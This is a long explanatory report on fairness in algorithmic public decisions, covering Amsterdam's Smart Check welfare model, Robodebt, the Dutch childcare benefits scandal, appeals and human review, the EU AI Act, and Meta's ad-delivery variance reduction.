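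Two lawsuits challenge the rule. In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two companies that help lenders comply with fair lending law sued in Washington, D.C. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the first case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

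## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare model built to be fair

Amsterdam voluntarily tested a welfare model for bias before relying on it, found some, and changed the model. US credit rules no longer press lenders to do the same. City officials began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to help choose which applications for social assistance to investigate. They wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigated cases, and avoid anything like the national childcare benefits scandal. They also gave journalists unusual access, so outsiders can follow much of what went wrong.

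### How a flag worked

In the ordinary process, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late while they investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites city figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

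The city intended Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The model used 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided data such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so that staff could see which features raised a score. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to enforcement.

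A flag alone was not enough to refuse someone benefits, but it could start an intrusive process. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the ordinary process flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits, as the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports explains in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The training data therefore covered people whom somebody already suspected. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so any prejudice among caseworkers could have entered the data.

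### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports obtained the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | 1.70 |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | 0.84 |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. A non-Dutch applicant whose paperwork was in order was much more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position. However, a flag was weaker evidence against a Dutch applicant than against a non-Dutch one.

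The measures disagree because the two groups have different base rates, the share of applicants who needed investigation. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.9 percent of those who needed no investigation, which implies a base rate of about 60 percent. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives 47 percent. With base rates this far apart, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every fairness measure, as the COMPAS dispute showed.

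The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials were most concerned about the harm of needless investigations and wanted to spread it evenly across groups. They thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable people. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's developers, similarly recommends looking at false positives when an intervention is punitive, and at false negatives when it helps people.

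The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city needs only the number of people wrongly flagged and the size of the group. To calculate a false positive rate, the city must know how many people needed no investigation, including those nobody investigated.

But equal shares do not give innocent applicants equal protection. If the city had lowered the share to 15 percent for non-Dutch applicants and let it rise to 15 percent for Dutch ones, with the same base rates, the model would still have flagged 37 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 28 percent of the Dutch ones. The measure divides by all applicants in a group, including those who did something wrong and so cannot be wrongly flagged. Someone who thinks fairness is owed above all to people with correct applications should prefer the false positive rate.

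### What reweighting repaired and what it worsened

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on real applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

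The developers tried to correct the nationality disparity with *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts during training. In the standard method, each combination of group and label gets a weight equal to the number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose the training data contain 600 Western and 400 non-Western cases, and 60 percent of all cases are labeled "investigation worthy".

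| | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |

Before the change, 50 percent of Western and 75 percent of non-Western cases have the label, and afterwards 60 percent of each group do. The developers then train the model as usual, except that a mistake about a non-Western person who needed no investigation now counts twice as much as the same mistake about a Western person. The model still receives no data on nationality. Features correlated with nationality become less useful for predicting the label, so they add less to everyone's score.

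In the city's tests, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share after reweighting, and the model appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that reweighting widened this difference. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

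Reweighting by nationality may explain the result for parents. It changes what the model learns about assets, addresses and previous benefits, and those changes apply to every applicant, so they can move errors onto a group that nobody has tried to balance.

A more accurate model could reduce several fairness gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off between fairness measures when it calls it mathematically guaranteed.

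Reweighting also depends on the assumption that the link between nationality and the label in the old data should not influence the model. If prejudiced caseworkers created the link, removing it corrects a mistake. If non-Western applicants really made more errors, perhaps because they found the forms harder to understand, clearer forms might have helped them more than reweighting. The city could not easily tell which was true, because its evidence came from the same caseworkers.

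### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one.

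One likely reason for the extra investigations is that the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. Suppose a model flags 60 percent of the applications that need investigating and 30 percent of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications need investigating, it makes 300 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. If only 70 do, it makes 42 correct flags and 279 wrong ones. A model trained on suspicious cases can therefore look efficient in testing but flag far too many people in use.

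A change in base rates can also undo equality between groups. In another invented example, 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B need investigating in the test data. Among applicants who don't need investigating, the model wrongly flags 37.5 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B, so the false positive share is 15 percent in both groups. If only 10 percent of each group needs investigating once the model is in use, the shares become 34 and 27 percent, although the model flags each kind of applicant at the same rate as before.

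This effect alone cannot explain what happened in Amsterdam. It would have hurt non-Dutch applicants, who had the higher base rate in the earlier data, but Dutch applicants did worse in the pilot. Nobody has established the cause, though the people applying may have changed after 2021 and 2022, when the earlier applications were made. The city's handbook warns that older data can lose predictive value as people's behaviour changes, as happened with pre-pandemic data after Covid-19.

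Some of the reversal could also be chance, and the percentage difference alone is not enough to tell. Suppose the model screened 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 88 men and 107 women, or 22 percent more women than men. A gap at least this large would arise about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either group. If it wrongly flagged 200 men and 244 women, the difference would still be 22 percent, but chance would be a much less plausible explanation.

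The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account of the pilot, which it says ran from April to August. Its evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is easier to check because it published the totals behind it, though those also came from the city. Privacy law prevented officials from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent them tests to run and received the aggregate results, as they describe in *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

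The audit therefore required some trust, although the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. More seriously, the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the direction of the results was the same. The journalists received results for only one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship, so they could not examine migrant women separately.

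In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to keep testing for about another year but conceded that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed to end the project the following April. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

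### The process the city went back to

Before the pilot, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that stopping the model was also a decision to return to a biased process.

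This is a good objection to the view that the city removed the unfairness by removing the model. But comparing ratios leaves out how many people each process affects. If caseworkers send 70 of every 1,000 applicants to investigators and half of them have done nothing wrong, 35 people face a needless investigation. A model that wrongly flags 150 people, with the same ratio between groups, does more harm.

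The city has done less to correct bias among its caseworkers than it did to correct the model. By 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. The city's 2024 draft letter to the council, *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, says that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take a course on working without prejudice. These safeguards may help, but neither tracks which applicants caseworkers wrongly send to investigators.

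Rotterdam had done much less testing. From 2017 to 2021, it ranked welfare recipients with a model and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The developers wrote a script to check whether some groups were over-represented, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. Rotterdam suspended the model after other internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove. The journalists found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch, but they had no data to compare how often it was wrong about each group.

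### What welfare recipients' representatives objected to

The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to the use of age as a sign of fraud and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

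The developers dropped age and some other variables, then continued. This addressed the council's advice about the model's inputs, but the council had objected to the whole experiment. De Koning thought there was too much emotion in the group for it ever to approve. But the council's point about proportion is reasonable, and better error rates would not fully answer it. The city wanted to analyse every applicant's data to improve the selection of a small minority.

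Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates thought the city should have worked on different problems. Benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, recipients had to document every relevant change in their lives, and they felt that officials distrusted them. Van der Vliet also said the council had always considered the existing caseworker system discriminatory.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised a further problem with reweighting. A model can treat men and women equally, and migrants and non-migrants equally, but still discriminate against migrant women. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags 20 migrant women, 10 migrant men, 10 other women and 20 other men. The false positive share is 15 percent for women, men, migrants and non-migrants alike, but migrant women are twice as likely to be wrongly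 flagged as migrant men. The developers could balance these four groups too, but they could always divide people into smaller groups, which would have fewer cases from which to detect a problem.

### A bad fit, an impossible task or the wrong question

De Koning's request for more time makes sense if the model was simply a bad fit, and the evidence supports much of this view. The training cases did not resemble ordinary applicants, the label was subjective and the cut-off was probably too low. The city could have had investigators examine a random sample of applications to get better data, then run the model in the background while caseworkers made the selections. It would then have discovered the reversal before anyone faced an investigation because of it. But a random sample would have subjected people to investigation without any reason to suspect them.

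The evidence that no fair model was possible is weaker. One failed pilot does not show that every other model would fail. De Zwart's point about small groups applies to caseworkers too, and so does the conflict between fairness measures, because caseworkers also make errors about groups with different base rates. If these arguments rule out a fair model, they also rule out fairness in any other imperfect way of choosing whom to investigate.

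A more modest conclusion is that no fairness measure can establish that a system is fair. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) argues that such measures and technical corrections are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination. It also matters what happens to the people selected, whether a human reviews the case, and whether someone can get a wrong decision corrected in time. In Amsterdam, equal false positive shares in a test did not ensure equal shares a year later. The city's duty therefore has to cover the process in use, and the city has to keep measuring whom it wrongly investigates, whether software or a caseworker selects them.

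The remaining question is whether a city should use predictions of behaviour to select poor people for investigation at all. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) draws on more than ten years of research and concludes that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations in areas such as social security. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts accepts part of Amnesty's case for stopping but thinks such systems could work in some cases if agencies build them properly. Because that takes so many experts, she doubts it is an efficient use of money and suggests preventing fraud instead.

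The city should have settled this question before it chose a fairness measure, because the answer determines whether there is a burden to distribute. But members of the elected city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the city had planned to start the pilot, after years of development. Even so, the council could not have changed the penalties that make a flag so threatening. The city says that national law obliges municipalities to punish people and creates distrust, so Parliament would have to change those penalties.

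Amsterdam could still choose what to look for. De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build a model to find residents who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. That model would also make mistakes and might overlook some groups more than others, but anyone it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

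## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal: what appeals can repair

Any agency that checks thousands of benefit claims will sometimes accuse an innocent person, whether it uses caseworkers or a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check. The agency may answer that it owes people a fair procedure, not a perfect one, and that anyone it has wronged can appeal. This defence is reasonable when the claimant loses little, as when an official cancels a false debt within a week, before she has paid anything. But in Australia, tribunal members cancelled false debts for years while the government kept issuing new ones, and in the Netherlands thousands of parents faced ruinous demands that the highest administrative court upheld.

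### How averaging created false debts

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated programme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The programme took a person's income for a whole period from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what she had reported, which did not require a trained model. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the recipient had to explain any discrepancy, and if she didn't, the government decided that she owed it money. It could then deduct the debt from her later benefits, keep her tax refund or take money from her bank account.

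This arithmetic fails because benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. A student works for 13 fortnights, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then studies for the other 13, earning nothing and claiming the full benefit. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

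| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $975 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,525 |

She reported everything correctly and now appears to owe $5,525. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the later inquiry, found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Averaging can also overstate what a recipient is entitled to, as it does for someone on this benefit all year who alternates between earning nothing and earning $1,000. Such errors did not offset the false debts, because the programme looked only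 for overpayments.

Robodebt left recipients to disprove debts that a creditor would normally have to prove. They sometimes needed years-old payslips to do so, since the programme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from answering the letters. The government treated their failure to reply as grounds for a debt.

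By the court's figures, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each on average. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court also refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

Officials had reason to know that the method was unlawful before they started. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme. Its head, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

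### Appeals that won and changed little

A recipient could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review her debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was not sufficient proof of a debt, and other members did the same in later cases. These decisions helped the people who had appealed. But according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, Holmes found that the Department of Human Services, which ran the programme, "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging.

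The department could do so because hardly anyone knew about the rulings. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the tribunal's first tier held its hearings in private, with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. Appealing to the second tier would have made the cases public, but the department accepted its losses, so later recipients had no way to learn that others with the same kind of debt had already won.

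The rulings did not reach the right officials either. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read the key 2017 decision. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee. The branch had other work, but it could surely have assigned someone to look for rulings that a whole programme was unlawful.

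The number of appeals was small too. Between March 2016 and March 2017 the tribunal set aside 960 of 2,699 decisions about debts to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017). Even if all 960 debts had come from averaging, which is unlikely, four years of appeals at that rate would have helped fewer than 4,000 people, under 1 percent of those with unlawful debts.

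By settling with the people who complained most effectively, the government also protected the programme. In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government recalculated it as zero, and her case ended without a ruling on averaging. A second woman, Deanna Amato, continued her case after the government refunded her money. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no proper legal basis, and it stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

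The tribunal members did what an appeals process is supposed to do for an individual, but the department failed in its separate duty to apply what it had learned to people who had not appealed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that officials identify rulings with wider legal significance and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and the release of algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

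### What compensation can repair

In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected through averaging. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that senior officials had known the programme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two members of the class action relied on these documents when they sought to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation. The Federal Court approved this settlement in June 2026.

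Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. The average share is therefore about A$3,800 before deductions. Most of those who repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence. Others can submit proof of their losses and receive more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The court expects the last individual payments in July 2028, 13 years after the programme began.

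A refund returns the $5,525 to the student in the example, but it doesn't change the fact that she couldn't pay her rent in the meantime. An appeal is a much better remedy if collection stops while it is pending. The royal commission recommended that officials generally not recover a debt while it is under review.

### The Dutch scandal: a harsh rule that courts upheld

Dutch parents who use childcare receive an allowance from the tax administration, which pays it in advance and checks their entitlement later. In the 2010s politicians wanted a hard line on fraud. The administration used a risk model trained on past applications and sent the highest-scoring new ones to staff for checking. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the model's use of whether an applicant had Dutch nationality was discriminatory and unlawful. A separate fraud team investigated whole childcare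 agencies and stopped the allowances of parents who used them, often without evidence against the individual parents.

The repayment rule made selection so dangerous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and a parent who could not prove she had paid all of her share lost the entire allowance. Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year, the allowance covers €12,000, and the parent must pay €3,000 but has receipts for only €2,700. The missing €300 is 2 percent of the total cost, so under a proportionate rule she would lose 2 percent of her allowance and repay €240. Under the strict rule she would have to repay the full €12,000, fifty times as much.

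Parents could object to the administration, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes. For years the Council held that the law did not allow repayments to be reduced proportionately. Lower courts mostly followed it, so a parent could get a careful hearing from an independent judge and still owe the full amount. The administration made matters worse by leaving objections unanswered for long periods and withholding documents from some parents' files.

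In October 2019 the Council changed its interpretation and held that the administration could reduce the allowance in proportion, although Parliament had not changed the relevant law. After its own review in 2021, the Council concluded that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the 2020 report of a parliamentary committee, blamed the administration, ministers, Parliament and the administrative courts. It said the courts had neglected their task of protecting individuals. The government resigned in January 2021. The tax administration has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and each is entitled to at least €30,000.

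The two appeals systems failed in nearly opposite ways. Australian tribunal members read the law correctly, but their unpublished rulings had no authority beyond the individual case. The Dutch Council of State misread the law, and because its published rulings had authority throughout the country, the mistake affected every parent, as did the correction after 2019.

An appeals process can therefore fulfil an agency's duty to a person if it applies a fair rule and corrects the error before she suffers serious harm. It cannot excuse an agency that knows the same error affects people who haven't appealed. Nor can it repair an unjust rule unless the judges have the power to reject or reinterpret it, and do so. The Council turned out to have had this power all along, but the legislators who wrote the harsh rule and the ministers who enforced it were also responsible.

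### What equal treatment would have left in place

Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. The same question applies to Robodebt. If it had sent false debts to men and women, or to migrants and non-migrants, at identical rates, it would have passed many tests of group fairness, but about 433,000 people would still have faced unlawful demands.

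The Dutch tax administration's use of nationality was a serious wrong in itself, and it affected who came under suspicion. But removing it would have left the repayment rule in place. If the administration had selected parents at random, it would still have demanded €12,000 over a missing €300, but from different people.

Equal treatment might have helped indirectly. US Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson argued in 1949 that officials who must impose a rule on everyone are less likely to choose an arbitrary one, because voters would punish them for it. Dutch politicians might have acted sooner if the strict rule had regularly hit well-connected families. Robodebt is a reason for caution, though, because it affected hundreds of thousands of people and still lasted four years. Nearly all of them were current or former benefit recipients, whose complaints politicians found easy to dismiss.

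### How many errors an appeal reaches

US health insurance provides unusually good figures on how often people appeal. Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, often require approval before they pay for treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers fully or partly denied about 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the denials that were appealed.

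Appeals therefore overturned about 306,000 denials, fewer than one in ten. We can't assume that 82 percent of the unappealed denials were also wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some people won by supplying a document missing from the first request. But if even a quarter were wrong, about 700,000 mistaken denials went uncorrected, more than twice as many as appeals overturned. The figures cover decisions by both staff and software, so they don't measure AI errors, but they show that appeals can have a high success rate and still leave most mistakes uncorrected.

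An appeals process can also create a gap between groups. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 80 percent of appeals succeed. If 30 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B appeal, the agency corrects 240 errors in group A and 80 in group B, leaving 760 and 920 people without their benefits. An auditor who examined only the original refusals would miss this disparity. The agency can reduce it by reviewing a random sample of refusals without waiting for appeals, and by reopening similar cases whenever someone wins an appeal.

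### Human review before the decision

Instead of relying on people to appeal, an agency can have an official check each output before acting on it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He found that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice, or override good advice in ways that add errors and bias. Such a policy can then make a faulty tool look safe, and it lets the agency blame the official who checked the output.

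According to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the Dutch scandal, staff who checked applications with a high risk score were not told why the model had scored them that way. They could look for mistakes in a parent's paperwork, but they could not judge whether her score was justified.

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. Since 2016 they have used a tool that scores calls about possible abuse or neglect on a scale of 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county will later remove the child from home. A worker sees the score and decides, sometimes with a supervisor, whether to open an investigation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), compared four years of these decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The disparity between the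 shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 9 percent after the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 percent under the algorithm alone. In interviews, the workers said they weighed the whole situation and compensated for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

For a time, a technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to display some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. The workers also had information the model did not use, including the caller's allegations.

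These results are evidence against the claim that human review never works, but they have limits. County officials objected that the comparison with the algorithm alone was hypothetical, since the county never let the score decide by itself. A smaller disparity also does not prove that the workers chose the right families. If they declined to investigate a report about a Black child in danger, the disparity would shrink and the child would be worse off. In the bail study mentioned earlier, the judges used their discretion to treat Black defendants more harshly than the tool recommended.

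Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it and to provide evidence that the planned oversight will work. He also wants the public to be able to review and reject the plan. He does not conclude that agencies should remove people from decisions. Allegheny County could point to its workers' record as evidence, but the Dutch tax administration could not have shown that its staff were able to correct scores, because they didn't know the reasons for them.

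### What benefit recipients think of a right of appeal

The people who depend on these systems may not find an appeal reassuring. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises surveys by Mengchen Dong and colleagues of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human official who might take eight weeks and an AI system that would decide sooner but wrongly reject 5 to 30 percent more claims. Many accepted a small loss of accuracy for a faster decision, but benefit recipients were more reluctant. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

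Some British participants were also told that they could appeal the AI's decision to a human administrator, which raised their trust only slightly. The appeal was hypothetical, so the result does not show how people would react to a process that had already helped them or someone they knew. Trust is also a poor measure of how well appeals work, since people can misjudge whether a process is good. Still, a recipient who expects to wait months without money has good reason to care more about the first decision than about the chance to reverse it. An agency that consults only the general public would probably underestimate this concern.

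### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them, called deployers. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. In an example from the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a tool that flags applications for a fraud check counts as high-risk even if a caseworker takes over after the flag. A system like Smart Check would therefore be covered.

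The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the authorities.

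Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. A system's design and the conditions of its use both contribute to the bias, and a regulator would struggle to prove that an official lacked awareness. A caseworker with five minutes per file may know about automation bias and still approve whatever the system recommends.

*Article 86* of the Act also gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. This right applies even when a human makes the final decision, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. It does not itself entitle anyone to a new decision.

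Most of these duties do not apply yet. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as benefits, credit and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex. The right to an explanation was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that the right has no practical effect before then, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

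The Dutch risk model would probably fall under the Act, since it learned from past cases. Robodebt might not, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and a program that divides someone's income by 26 follows a formula that officials gave it. A European agency could therefore repeat Robodebt's central mistake without taking on any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, although data protection and administrative law would still apply.

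## Advertising and generative AI: fairness across many outputs

An appeal can correct a false debt because the person affected receives a letter about it, but someone who never sees an advertisement for a flat receives no decision to appeal against. The advertisement may be entirely accurate, and the people who see it have no complaint. An auditor can find the unfairness only by counting who saw the advertisement.

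### How a neutral audience becomes a skewed one

In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by civil rights groups and created a separate portal for housing, job and credit advertisements, where advertisers had fewer ways to choose whom to reach. ProPublica and researchers then tested the portal and still found biased delivery. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) cites audits that also found housing and job advertisements went to audiences skewed by race and gender, even when the advertiser had asked for a balanced audience.

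The skew can arise in the auction that determines which advertisement a user sees. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to rank the competitors:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Meta usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

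Suppose a landlord wants to reach everyone in a city. Meta bids $10 on the landlord's behalf and predicts that 3 percent of women and 2 percent of men will click. If we ignore the quality score, the advertisement is worth 0.30 for a woman and 0.20 for a man. If a rival advertisement is worth 0.25 for every user, only women will see the landlord's. Real auctions have many rivals and a separate prediction for each user, so the split is less extreme, but a one-point difference in predicted click rates can still produce a much larger difference in who sees the advertisement. The platform's own prediction causes the split here, since the rival values everyone equally, whereas under *Teal* a rival advertiser's preferences kept new mothers from seeing a job advertisement.

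### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case at the same time. The department called the case its first to challenge algorithmic bias under the Act. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on users' race and sex to predict which advertisements would interest them. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) makes no finding of liability. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and promised to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

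The system compares two audiences. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is everyone in that group who has seen the advertisement in question. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It then calculates

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|.

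Here is an invented example:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Delivered share | 9% | 16% | 66% | 9% |
| Difference in points | 6 | 4 | 11 | 1 |

The differences add up to 22 points, and the variance is half that, or 11 percent. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 11 of every 100 views from white users to the other groups.

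These are shares of views, so heavy users count for more. If 100 eligible women each saw 300 advertisements in the past month and 100 eligible men each saw 100, women are half of the people but 75 percent of the baseline. A housing advertisement with 75 percent of its views from women would then have a variance of zero. The system removes the skew that delivery adds for a particular advertisement, but does not correct any skew in platform use.

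Once an advertisement has enough views to measure its variance, the system checks it repeatedly and adjusts the bids. A trained model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of a user, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid would bring the two audiences closer. In the landlord's case, raising the bid for a man from $10 to $13 makes the advertisement worth 0.26, just enough to beat the rival.

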